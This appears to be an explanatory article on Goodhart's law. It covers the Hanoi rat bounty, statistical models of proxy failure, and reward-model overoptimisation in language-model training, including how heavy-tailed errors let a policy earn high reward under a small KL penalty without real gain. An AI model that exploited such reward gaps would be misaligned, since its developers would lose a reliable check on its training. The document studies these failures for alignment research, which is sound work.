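# Why optimised proxy measures fail: the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

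## What does Goodhart's law say, and what needs explaining?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks something people care about tends to stop tracking it once they use the measure as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. Writers now apply it to school examinations, public policy and the training of AI systems. The law does not explain why measures fail this way. Economists, statisticians and AI researchers have since offered several explanations, which do not all predict the same kind of failure.

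### The rat bounty in Hanoi

In 1902 the French administration of Hanoi feared that plague would arrive from southern China. Researchers had recently shown that rat fleas carry the disease, and brown rats were breeding in the new sewers under the French quarter. The city first hired Vietnamese catchers to hunt the rats in the sewers. According to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, which draws on the historian Michael Vann, the catchers killed 20,114 rats on their best day but still could not keep up with the breeding. The city then offered the public one cent per rat tail. Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that officials asked for tails because they did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall.

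Tails arrived by the thousand, but after about three months officials noticed live rats without tails just outside the city. They later found villages where people farmed rats, and a black market that moved rats to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam. Catchers earned two cents for the tails of a pair of rats whether they killed the animals or let them go. If they let the pair go, they could hope for a share of its offspring, which Saigoneer puts at 35 to 70 a year.

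It is less certain how much harm the bounty did. Vann told Saigoneer that the French were furious to be spending money on a scheme that was "actually increasing the number of rats in Hanoi". But Vann also warned Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that colonial statistics, including the daily count of dead rats, were a best guess. Even an accurate count of tails could not show how many rats were still alive. The farms and the tailless rats are good evidence that a tail no longer meant a dead rat, but nobody knows how much the rat population grew, if it grew at all.

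This case illustrates the five terms that the explanations use. The *goal*, G, is the quantity that someone wants to improve, here a city with fewer rats. The *proxy*, M, is the measure that stands in for the goal, here the number of tails. The *controller* reads the proxy and acts on it, as the city authorities did when they counted tails and paid for them. The *agents* are the people whom the proxy rewards, here anyone with a tail to sell. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard this arrangement pushes the proxy upwards. A bounty of ten cents would have created more pressure than a bounty of one cent.

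The French wanted fewer rats in order to keep out the plague, so the size of the rat population was itself a proxy. Tails were a proxy for dead rats, dead rats for a smaller rat population, and a smaller population for less disease. Any of these links could have failed, and the sellers broke the first by selling tails from rats they hadn't killed.

### Three wordings, three claims

Goodhart said at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that any statistical regularity people have observed "will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The regularity is a relationship between two quantities, such as the money supply and national income. Goodhart did not predict that the measure would become inaccurate or that the policy would do harm. A central bank can still count money accurately after the relationship has collapsed. Goodhart's later account, *Goodhart's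 law* (2018), describes the sentence as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation of what had happened to monetary targets in several countries by 1975.

Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, takes the law to be about regularities that are genuine but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. This excludes chance correlations, which will vanish in new data whether or not anybody acts on them.

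The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, and describes the new wording as more succinct and more general than Goodhart's. It is much more general because it omits the statistical regularity and the words "tend to", so it applies without qualification to every measure that becomes a target. Strathern's own example was narrower. Once everyone expects students to get an upper-second-class degree, examiners can no longer use that result to tell students apart.

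Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, dates from about the same time as Goodhart's. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think it arguably came first. Campbell claimed that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt the indicator become, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it is meant to track. An indicator can be corrupted without harming the process, as when a clerk falsifies a school's marks but the lessons go on as before. If teachers drop history to make time for test practice, however, the education gets worse. Neither Goodhart nor Strathern asserted this damage to the process itself.

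The Hanoi case supports Goodhart's and Strathern's statements because the old relation between tails and dead rats collapsed and the tail count stopped being a useful measure. It supports Campbell's second claim only if the officials were right that the bounty was increasing the number of rats.

### When the measure is the goal

The writer Dan Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that Strathern's wording cannot be right as it stands. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is there to control. Likewise, the number of smallpox cases remains a good measure however hard a vaccination programme works to reduce it. Davies reads Goodhart as making a point about intermediate quantities, which people target because they believe them to be related to what they want. Davies's second essay, *trying to do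 something you probably shouldn't*, offers biographical support for this reading. Goodhart was one of the international advisers on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the start of modern inflation targeting, and an opponent of targets would be unlikely to take on that work.

In the notation above, Davies is describing the case where M and G are the same quantity. The gap between them is zero in every possible state of the world, so optimising M harder cannot widen it.

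A reader of the second essay replied that health officials can't count smallpox cases, only detected or reported ones, and that an official can lower the number of detected cases by testing less. Davies allows that a direct measure may be inaccurate but treats inaccuracy as a different problem from Goodhart's. The two problems are hard to separate, because an official who cuts back on testing improves the figure without preventing any infections, much as the tail-sellers did. Davies is right that Strathern's sentence is false of any measure identical with the goal, but such measures are rare, as the reader's objection shows. In practice most targets are proxies, some much more closely linked to the goal than others, and an explanation of Goodhart's law has to show how that link breaks.

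### Four outcomes that people call failure

"Breaks" is still too vague, because people use it for at least four different results:

- The correlation falls, so that the cases with a high proxy value are no longer so reliably the cases with a high goal value.
- The goal rises less than the score.
- The goal stops rising while the score carries on.
- The goal gets worse as the score improves.

Manheim and Garrabrant's short paper includes all four kinds of failure. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, which concerns correlation. Their opening sentences describe optimisation that has become "ineffective or harmful", meaning the goal has stopped rising or started to fall. In their simplest model, the goal is merely lower than the proxy would suggest.

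It matters which of these someone has in mind, since a fall in correlation and a loss to the goal can each occur without the other. Take an invented school in which a pupil's test score equals the pupil's knowledge plus a random marking error. Knowledge varies between pupils with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 points, and the error has a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between score and knowledge is then

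10 / √(10² + 5²) ≈ 0.89.

Now suppose that the school teaches its weakest pupils so well that they nearly catch up with the strongest, and the spread in knowledge shrinks to 2.5 points. The correlation becomes

2.5 / √(2.5² + 5²) ≈ 0.45.

It has halved, although the test is just as accurate as it was and the average pupil knows more than before, which is what the school wanted. The score has become a poor way to rank these pupils, the same complaint Strathern made about degrees.

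Conversely, the correlation can hold while the outcome gets worse. Suppose instead that the school drills its pupils for the test, and that this raises every score by ten points but lowers every pupil's knowledge by ten points. The correlation between scores and knowledge stays at 0.89, because shifting every value of a variable by the same amount doesn't change its correlation with another. An inspector who checked only the correlation would not notice that every pupil knew less.

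Averages are the better guide to what the controller should do next. If the average score has risen by 20 points and average knowledge by 12, the school is overstating its progress but has no reason to stop. If knowledge rose by 12 some time ago and has not changed since, further effort on scores is wasted. If the gain in knowledge reached 12 and has since fallen to 8, the school pushed too far, though its pupils are still better off than if nobody had set a target. The target is worse than no target only if knowledge drops below its starting level. Popular accounts of Goodhart's law tend to skip to this last case, with Hanoi as the example.

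### Selection, intervention and incentives

A controller can push on a proxy in three ways, and each leaves room for different things to go wrong.

*Selection* means choosing among cases that already exist. A university that admits the applicants with the highest test scores is selecting, without changing what any applicant knows. Manheim and Garrabrant describe selection with a threshold. Let *s* be a possible state of the world, with goal value G(*s*) and proxy value M(*s*). The controller does not know enough to act on G directly, so it picks a number *c* and accepts only the states in which M(*s*) ≥ *c*. Raising *c* increases the selection pressure, and so does choosing the winner from a larger pool, because the best score among ten thousand applicants will usually be higher than the best among ten.

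*Intervention* means acting on the system to change one of its variables. The university might coach its applicants in test technique, or an administrator might alter the marks. The scores then have causes that they did not have when somebody first noticed that high scorers knew more. That observation may be a poor guide to what happens next, even if it was correct at the time.

*Incentives* work through other people. The controller attaches a reward to the proxy and leaves the agents to raise it. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as a change in what the agent is after:

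agent's new goal = agent's old goal + M.

An incentive adds to an agent's existing goals rather than replacing them. When Hanoi began paying a cent per rat tail, people still cared about their own time, safety and income. The payment didn't make them care about plague control, so they looked for the way to produce a tail that took the least time, risk and expense. Agents who respond to an incentive do their own selecting and intervening, often with far better knowledge of the system than the controller has. Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect, after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed the snakes. They describe that story only as "supposed", and the Hanoi case is better documented because Vann found the official daily tallies in the archives.

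### The four-type list and what it leaves out

The best-known classification of the causes comes from the same line of work. Garrabrant proposed it in 2017, as a list of "(at least) four" mechanisms, and the 2018 paper with Manheim developed it:

- In regressional failure, choosing the cases with the highest proxy values also chooses the cases with the luckiest errors, so the goal falls short of the score.
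- In extremal failure, the pressure drives the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds.
- In causal failure, the controller intervenes and raises the proxy by a path that does not run through the goal.
- In adversarial failure, agents with aims of their own respond to the proxy in ways that break its link to the goal.

The types often occur together. The Hanoi case was adversarial because the sellers had aims of their own, but it also had the structure of a causal failure because they produced tails while leaving the rats alive. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed, since neither gave a formal statement to match.

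"At least four" was a sensible hedge, because other fields describe further candidates. In one economic model, employees neglect whatever part of their work nobody measures, even without lucky errors or cheating. In control theory, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback, a controller can wipe out a correlation by doing its job well. Related work is about how many different situations a controller can tell apart and how many different responses it has available. Davies, borrowing from the management theorist Stafford Beer, treats Goodhart's law in these terms, as one of several ways to go wrong when steering a complex system through "a narrow bandwidth information channel". Whether all of these are one underlying mechanism is disputed.

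## Why does picking the highest score disappoint when nobody cheats?

Even when nobody cheats, someone who picks the highest-scoring candidate will, on average, get less than the score indicates. This is regressional failure, in which selection favours luck as well as merit. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental of their four types. The size of the shortfall depends on how often the score contains very large errors.

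### Normal errors

Suppose that each candidate's score is the goal value plus an error that has nothing to do with it:

M = G + error.

Let G and the error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. Write Var(G) and Var(error) for their variances, which are the squares of their standard deviations. If a candidate with goal value *g* has scored *m*, the error must have been *m* − *g*. The probability of that combination is proportional to

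exp(−*g*² / 2Var(G)) × exp(−(*m* − *g*)² / 2Var(error)).

The left-hand factor favours values of *g* near zero, because most candidates are ordinary. The right-hand factor favours values near *m*, because most errors are small. Their product is another bell curve, with its centre where *g*/Var(G) = (*m* − *g*)/Var(error). Solving for *g* gives the average goal value among candidates who score *m*:

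E[G | M = *m*] = *m* × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and shows that it also holds approximately for any distribution of errors, provided that G is normal and the errors are small. In the invented school, the standard deviation is 10 points for knowledge and 5 for marking errors, so the fraction is 100/125, or 0.8. Pupils who score 20 points above the mean are therefore, on average, 16 points above the mean in knowledge.

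If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half and scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.4. The average maximum of *n* normal draws is about (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. That is 2.5 for a pool of 100 and 3.9 for a pool of 10,000. Multiplying by √2 gives the winner's average score, and half of that is the winner's average goal value.

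| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's goal value | Highest goal value in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

When errors are independent and have thin tails, the gap between score and goal value widens as the pool grows, but the goal value keeps rising. Each extra point of score adds half a point of goal value, however high the score already is. Gao and colleagues observe that if this kind of error were a measure's only flaw, the goal value would always rise with the proxy.

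### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts see the same effect in forecasts. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each with a normal error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased (right on average), but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive. An analyst who picks that option and believes the estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

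The analyst can be disappointed even when no choice could have been better, as in this example. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. If they lie three standard deviations apart, those figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

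Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction. The analyst combines each estimate with a prior, which describes how the true values of such options are spread. In the normal model, this means applying the formula above. A winner that scored 3.5 in a field of 100 gets a forecast of 1.8. Choosing it for its high score doesn't bias the forecast, because 1.8 is already the average true value of all options with that score.

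If all the scores are equally noisy, the correction shrinks them by the same fraction, which improves the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged. If some scores are noisier than others, the correction can change the choice. Suppose Var(G) is 1, candidate A scores 3 on a test with an error variance of 3, and candidate B scores 2 on a test with an error variance of 0.25. The corrected values are 0.75 for A and 1.6 for B, so the controller should prefer B.

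*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the guarantee against disappointment lapses if the assumed prior differs from the true one. Smith and Winkler propose a hierarchical model, which estimates the prior from the candidates themselves. For example, if scores have a variance of 2 and repeated testing shows that errors contribute 1, then G must contribute the other 1. With enough candidates, the variance can be estimated accurately, but the data reveal little about the shape of the far tail, where there are few scores. Someone who wrongly assumed normal errors would halve even extreme scores, expecting 50 from a candidate who scored 100.

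A correct prior removes the disappointment entirely, but not the loss of value. The best-scoring candidate of 100 is still worth only 1.8 when someone in the pool was worth 2.5, and only a more accurate measure would recover the difference. Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional failure cannot be avoided, which is true of this loss but not of the disappointment.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The reassuring result for normal errors depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose half the candidates are ordinary, with G = 0, and half are good, with G = 2. To score *m*, an ordinary candidate needs an error of *m*, while a good one needs an error of only *m* − 2. The table shows how many times more likely a good candidate is than an ordinary one to get a given score, for three kinds of error.

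| Score | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Exponential error, average 1 | Power-law error, density falling as 1/*x*⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 403 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 10 | 66 million | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | about 10⁸⁶ | 7.4 | 1.08 |

With normal errors, a higher score is always stronger evidence of a good candidate. With exponential errors, the evidence stops getting stronger, because an error two points larger is less likely by the same factor at every level. With power-law errors, the evidence fades as scores get very high. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 98, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence that the candidate is good.

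A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens when a controller accepts only scores above a threshold *t* and keeps raising it. Their proof divides the candidates who pass into four groups by goal value:

- Some have a very low goal value and an error even larger than *t*. Both are rare, so this group is tiny.
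- Some have an ordinary goal value and an error that supplies nearly all of *t*.
- Some owe their score partly to a fairly large goal value and partly to a fairly large error. This is unlikely, because under heavy tails one huge error is more probable than two moderate strokes of luck.
- Some have a goal value close to *t* or above it. The proof assumes that such values are much rarer than errors of that size.

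As *t* rises, almost everyone who passes has an ordinary goal value and a huge error. The better candidates have hardly any advantage, because the tail of the error is nearly flat over the few points that separate them from the others. The average goal value of those who pass therefore returns to the average of the whole pool, and the controller does no better than picking at random.

The theorem requires the error to be independent of the goal and *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. The goal must have a finite mean, and its tail must be much thinner than the error's, because otherwise rare winners with enormous goal values could pull up the average. If goal and error had identical distributions, each would make up half of a high score on average, however heavy the tails. A companion theorem covers independent errors whose tails are thinner than any exponential.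 With such errors, the goal's expected value grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided the goal has a finite mean and no upper limit.

This is still regressional failure, because the rule M = G + error holds at every level of the score, with the same distribution of errors, and the controller has only selected more and more of the error. But the goal now rises and then falls, which normally distributed errors could not produce.

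### Weak, strong and benign

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, define degrees of failure by a correlation. Let α be the fraction of candidates that the controller keeps, such as the top 1%, and let ρ_α be the correlation between M and G within that fraction. They call the failure *weak* if ρ_α comes close to zero as selection tightens and *strong* if it becomes negative. A third label, *infinite*, is for cases in which the expected goal falls without limit. Their main theorems assume independent errors and specify both distributions:

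| Goal | Error | Correlation among top scorers | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls towards zero, very slowly | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Exactly zero past a certain threshold | Levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Turns negative, then returns to zero | Rises, then returns to its average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | Approaches one | Keeps rising |

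Among candidates who pass the threshold, score and goal value are negatively correlated, even though the error is independent of the goal. Candidates with lower goal values need larger errors to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error exceeds it on average. For example, with a threshold of 10 and an error density that falls as 1/*x*^3.5, passing candidates with G = 0 score 16.7 on average, while those with G = 1 average 16.0.

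El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that when the goal is uniformly distributed and the errors follow a power law, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal may be unsafe for choosing anything narrower than the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% would take a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures are not a general rule. In an example where the goal also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the error's, the problem began only when the controller kept about one candidate in four million.

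They also tried log-normal errors with a uniform goal. In their numerical results, the expected goal appeared to rise, fall and then rise again, but they were unsure the computation was reliable. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues covers this case because log-normal errors are subexponential and the goal is bounded. Any second rise must therefore be temporary, and the expected goal must eventually return to its average.

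Correlation is a poor basis for these labels, for the reason that the school example gave earlier. Under normal errors the failure counts as weak, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang gloss as further optimisation being useless, yet the goal keeps rising. The correlation falls only because the top scorers have such similar scores that the differences between them are mostly noise. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, redefined the terms by what happens to the expected goal as the threshold rises:

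- *No Goodhart*: the correlation stays positive and the expected goal approaches its maximum.
- *Benign*: the correlation goes to zero, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum.
- *Weak*: the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: the expected goal goes to its minimum.

Under these definitions, normally distributed errors are benign. A uniformly distributed goal with power-law errors, the standard example of strong failure in 2024, now counts as weak failure because the goal ends at its average rather than its minimum.

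### Why a KL penalty may not help

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a *reward model*, which is a model trained to predict human judgements, scores the language model's outputs. Training then pushes the language model towards high scores. The reward model is most accurate on outputs like those it learned from, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The standard penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the original model produces output *x* with probability Q(*x*) and the new model with probability P(*x*), the divergence is

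KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*x*) × log(P(*x*) / Q(*x*)).

For each output, the logarithm measures how many times more often the new model produces it, and the sum averages this over the new model's outputs. Identical models have a divergence of zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Training maximises the average score minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

The weakness of this penalty is that it stays small when a rare output becomes much more common. Suppose the original model's scores have a power-law tail, so that the probability of scoring above *t* is 1/*t*³. One output in a million then scores above 100. A new model that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the original, raises its average score by more than a point and incurs a penalty of about 0.08 nats. If it instead produced outputs that score above 10,000 once in every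 10,000 attempts, the average would again rise by more than a point, but the penalty would be less than 0.002 nats. If the probability of scoring above *t* were exp(−*t*), the penalties for the same two changes would be about 0.94 and 1.0 nats, so producing rarer, higher-scoring outputs would not reduce the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. Some new distribution always has an arbitrarily high average while diverging arbitrarily little from the original. They extend the result to language models, using the facts that each new token (a word or piece of a word) is added to the end of the text and that the score depends only on the finished text. Neither theorem requires the error to be independent of the goal. If the goal has a thin tail, a model that stays very close to the original cannot do much better on the goal. So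 some models have arbitrarily high reward, almost no KL penalty and no more real value than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, so the goal could still improve. They are more worried about setups that hold the divergence near a fixed target, because inflating a few scores may then raise the reward more than improving the typical answer would. Capping the reward would rule out the catastrophe, but it does harm where extreme outcomes really occur. For example, capped rewards would give a trading system no incentive to seek the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

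They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the goal without limit if the goal and error are independent, both have thin tails, and the goal has no upper bound. The model that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(M/β), up to a constant. Since M is the goal plus the error, this factor splits into exp(G/β) × exp(error/β). When the goal and error are independent, the first factor changes only the distribution of the goal, and the second changes only the distribution of the error.

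To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They collected both models' scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They then used a search algorithm to look for texts that Starling would score very highly. The highest-scoring text it found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats, and doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is evidence of thin tails, but only for two small models, and the tail of the error has to be inferred from the tail of the score.

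Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with *Rényi divergence*, which penalises large changes in the probability of rare outputs more heavily. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 4.6 nats where KL is 0.08, and 9.2 where KL is less than 0.002. They prove that capping the Rényi divergence limits how far the average score can rise, for a class of tails that includes some heavier than exponential but no power laws. This limit applies to the proxy, and the theorem does not guarantee that the goal improves. Their experiments used artificially heavy-tailed rewards, made by raising an ordinary reward model's scores to powers of up to 10. This leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, so it would not affect someone who picks the best of *n* outputs. It matters in training because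 a single enormous score can outweigh many moderate ones.

### When the error depends on the goal

If a reward model's errors were thin-tailed and independent of the goal, more optimisation would always help. But Gao and colleagues found that performance on the goal, as measured by a larger reward model, eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of the goal, since outputs that the reward model greatly overrates may also be bad.

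Dependence alone need not cause a fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi study the case where goal and error are jointly normal with covariance *c*, which is positive if better candidates tend to get luckier errors. For high thresholds *m*, the expected goal is approximately

*m* × (Var(G) + *c*) / (Var(G) + Var(error) + 2*c*).

In the school example, the fraction is 0.8 when *c* is 0, 0.71 when *c* is 25, and 1 when *c* is −25. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, but a weaker condition is enough. The numerator is the covariance between goal and score, so the goal keeps rising with the score if the two were positively correlated to begin with.

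Thin tails offer less protection when the goal and the measure are not jointly normal. Kwa and colleagues describe a normally distributed goal with a standard deviation of 1 and a measure that is exact for candidates whose goal value lies outside the range from −1 to 1. For the middling candidates inside that range, the measure adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every goal value, yet almost all very high scores belong to middling candidates with lucky errors. The average goal value of candidates who score above the threshold falls from about 0.74 at a threshold of 1 to about 0.32 at a threshold of 4. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average as zero. The correct limit is 1, because the best of the middling candidates need the least luck to pass, but they are right that the average can fall as the threshold rises and that it never grows without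 limit.

Heavy tails and dependence together can leave the controller worse off than no selection at all. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second model, the goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and large errors occur almost only where the goal is close to zero. The error has a power-law density that falls as 1/*x*^*b*, and the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b* − 1), where *m* is the selection threshold. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter if *b* is 3, and to a sixteenth if *b* is 5. A larger *b* means a thinner tail, so thinner tails make this failure worse, because they tie a given large error to an even lower goal value. The opposite happens with independent errors. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that thinner tails are not always safer.

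El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case of infinite failure also depends on where the large errors fall. They keep the average error at zero and its variance constant at every goal value, but give the worst candidates the heaviest-tailed errors. As selection tightens, the expected goal value of the selected candidates falls without limit. An auditor who checked the error's average and variance at every goal value would find nothing wrong with this measure.

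## Why do proxies that work in ordinary cases fail in extreme ones?

People usually choose a proxy because it has tracked the goal in the cases they have seen. Optimisation then leads to unfamiliar cases, where the proxy may track the goal badly or not at all. This is extremal failure, and it can happen even when luck plays no part in the scores. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two forms. In *model insufficiency*, the relation between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but the proxy is a simplification that is accurate only in the familiar range. In a *change in regime*, the relation itself changes beyond some point.

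### A straight line through a curve

Suppose the invented school is choosing among study programmes that differ only in their weekly hours of homework, *h*. A programme raises a pupil's knowledge by

G = 4*h* − 0.2*h*².

The school doesn't know this formula. It has results only from programmes with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, where the average gains were 0, 3.8, 7.2, 10.2 and 12.8 points. The best-fitting straight line is

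M = 0.4 + 3.2*h*.

Within the observed range, this line is never wrong by more than 0.4 points, and its correlation with the true gain is 0.997. The school then uses the line to rank programmes with longer hours.

| Hours of homework | Predicted gain (M) | True gain (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.2 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 32.4 | 20 |
| 20 | 64.4 | 0 |
| 25 | 80.4 | −25 |

At four hours the squared term subtracts only 3.2 points, so the school loses little by ignoring it. At 20 hours it subtracts 80 points, which cancels the whole gain. Beyond ten hours, every extra hour raises the prediction and lowers the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same mistake in machine learning, where a model leaves out higher powers of a variable because they are small in the observed data.

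The goal rises and then falls here, as it did with heavy-tailed errors, but the remedies for noise don't work. Suppose each pupil's measured gain also includes a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Increasing the number of pupils in each programme from ten to 1,000 cuts the standard error of the estimated slope (its typical distance from the value it would reach with unlimited data) from 0.5 to 0.05. But the slope approaches 3.2 and the forecast for 20 hours approaches 64.4, so the extra data only makes the school more confident in a forecast that is wrong by 64 points. Shrinking all the predictions by the same fraction doesn't help either, because the 25-hour programme still comes first.

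The school could fit a curve instead of a line. With ten pupils per programme, the standard error of the squared term would be 0.42, twice the term's size, and the school would probably miss the bend. With 1,000 pupils per programme, it would detect the bend, but its forecast for 20 hours would still have a standard error of about 14 points, because the effect of a small error in the squared term grows quickly with distance from the data.

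Even this limited remedy fails when the regime changes. Suppose pupils who do more than 12 hours of homework start to lose sleep, which lowers their scores by 30 points. Data on programmes of up to four hours would not show this, however many pupils took part. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The relation between readings and wind damage then changes at the top of the scale, and no number of readings in light winds would reveal the change.

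In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare regressional failure to interpolation, which estimates values within the range of the data, and extremal failure to extrapolation, which estimates values beyond it. They consider extremal failure harder to anticipate because weak optimisation stays within the familiar range and may give no warning. A Bayesian controller could in principle allow for bends and thresholds in its prior, but they doubt that any prior can foresee the faults of proposals optimised to look good to it.

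### When the proxy runs into a boundary

The goal can also start to fall when both goal and proxy follow straight lines. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows how this happens in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns which actions earn reward. The system's *policy* sets how likely it is to take each action in each state of its environment.

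Their account describes each policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's total expected reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward function is a direction in which total reward rises at a constant rate. The possible policies fill a flat-sided solid with no dents, because frequencies cannot be negative and must fit the way the environment works.

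For example, suppose someone is walking in a fenced field. The proxy is the distance they walk north, and the goal is the distance north minus the distance east. The goal increases fastest to the north-west, 45° away from north, where the proxy increases fastest.

1. The walker starts inside the field and heads due north. Each kilometre adds one point to the proxy and one to the goal.
2. After 6 km the walker reaches a fence that runs 1 km north for every 2 km east. The only way to get further north is to follow it. Each further kilometre north now costs 2 km east, so the proxy gains a point and the goal loses one.
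3. The walk ends at a corner 8 km north and 4 km east of the start. The proxy has reached 8, while the goal has fallen from 6 to 4.

The formula for the goal is the same throughout. North was a good direction only while the walker could go north without going east.

A fence doesn't always cause a reversal. If the goal were the distance north minus a quarter of the distance east, it would be only 14° from the proxy, and each further kilometre north along the fence would still add half a point to the goal. The goal can fall only if its angle to the proxy exceeds the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the fence, which here is about 27°. Even then it may not fall, because if the goal were to the north-east, following the fence would help.

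A real training run can meet many such boundaries. If it always takes the fastest available route to more proxy reward, the reward rises more slowly after each boundary, because the boundaries it meets are increasingly close to perpendicular to the proxy's direction. Karwowski and colleagues argue that this is why a reversal becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

They tested the idea in small simulated environments: grids, grids with a cliff edge, branching trees, and environments with random transitions between states. In each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two to make ten proxies increasingly far from the true reward. They increased optimisation pressure by making the policy less random. After scaling true reward from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, they measured how far it fell from its peak to its value under full optimisation.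 They call this the *normalised drop height*.

True reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. The drops were larger and began earlier when the proxy was further from the true reward, and they were smaller for agents that gave little weight to the future. The number of states made no clear difference. The experiments establish that a reversal can happen without noise or an unusual environment. The 19.3% figure is weak evidence of how often real systems fail, because designers don't draw their proxies at random.

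The same geometry gives a rule for stopping training early. The designer states the largest angle θ that could separate the proxy from the goal. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its gain in the interior. In the field, each kilometre walked takes the walker 1 km north in the open and 0.45 km north along the fence. If θ is 45°, the threshold is 0.71, so the walker stops at the fence, where the goal is at its peak. If θ is 14°, the threshold is 0.24, so the walker continues along it.

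The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but the average loss of true reward compared with full optimisation ranged from about 10% in the random environments to 44% in the cliff environment. This is because the rule stops training as soon as continuing might reduce reward under *any* goal within the angle θ, even though continuing would increase reward under most of them. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. The rule also depends on knowing θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates it.

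### A learned reward that looks predictive

The economist Joshua Gans, in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. The goal is the probability that the answer is acceptable. The learned reward gives a weight of 0.6 to that probability and 0.4 to a spurious feature that human raters happened to favour.

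| Answer | Share of the original model's answers | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
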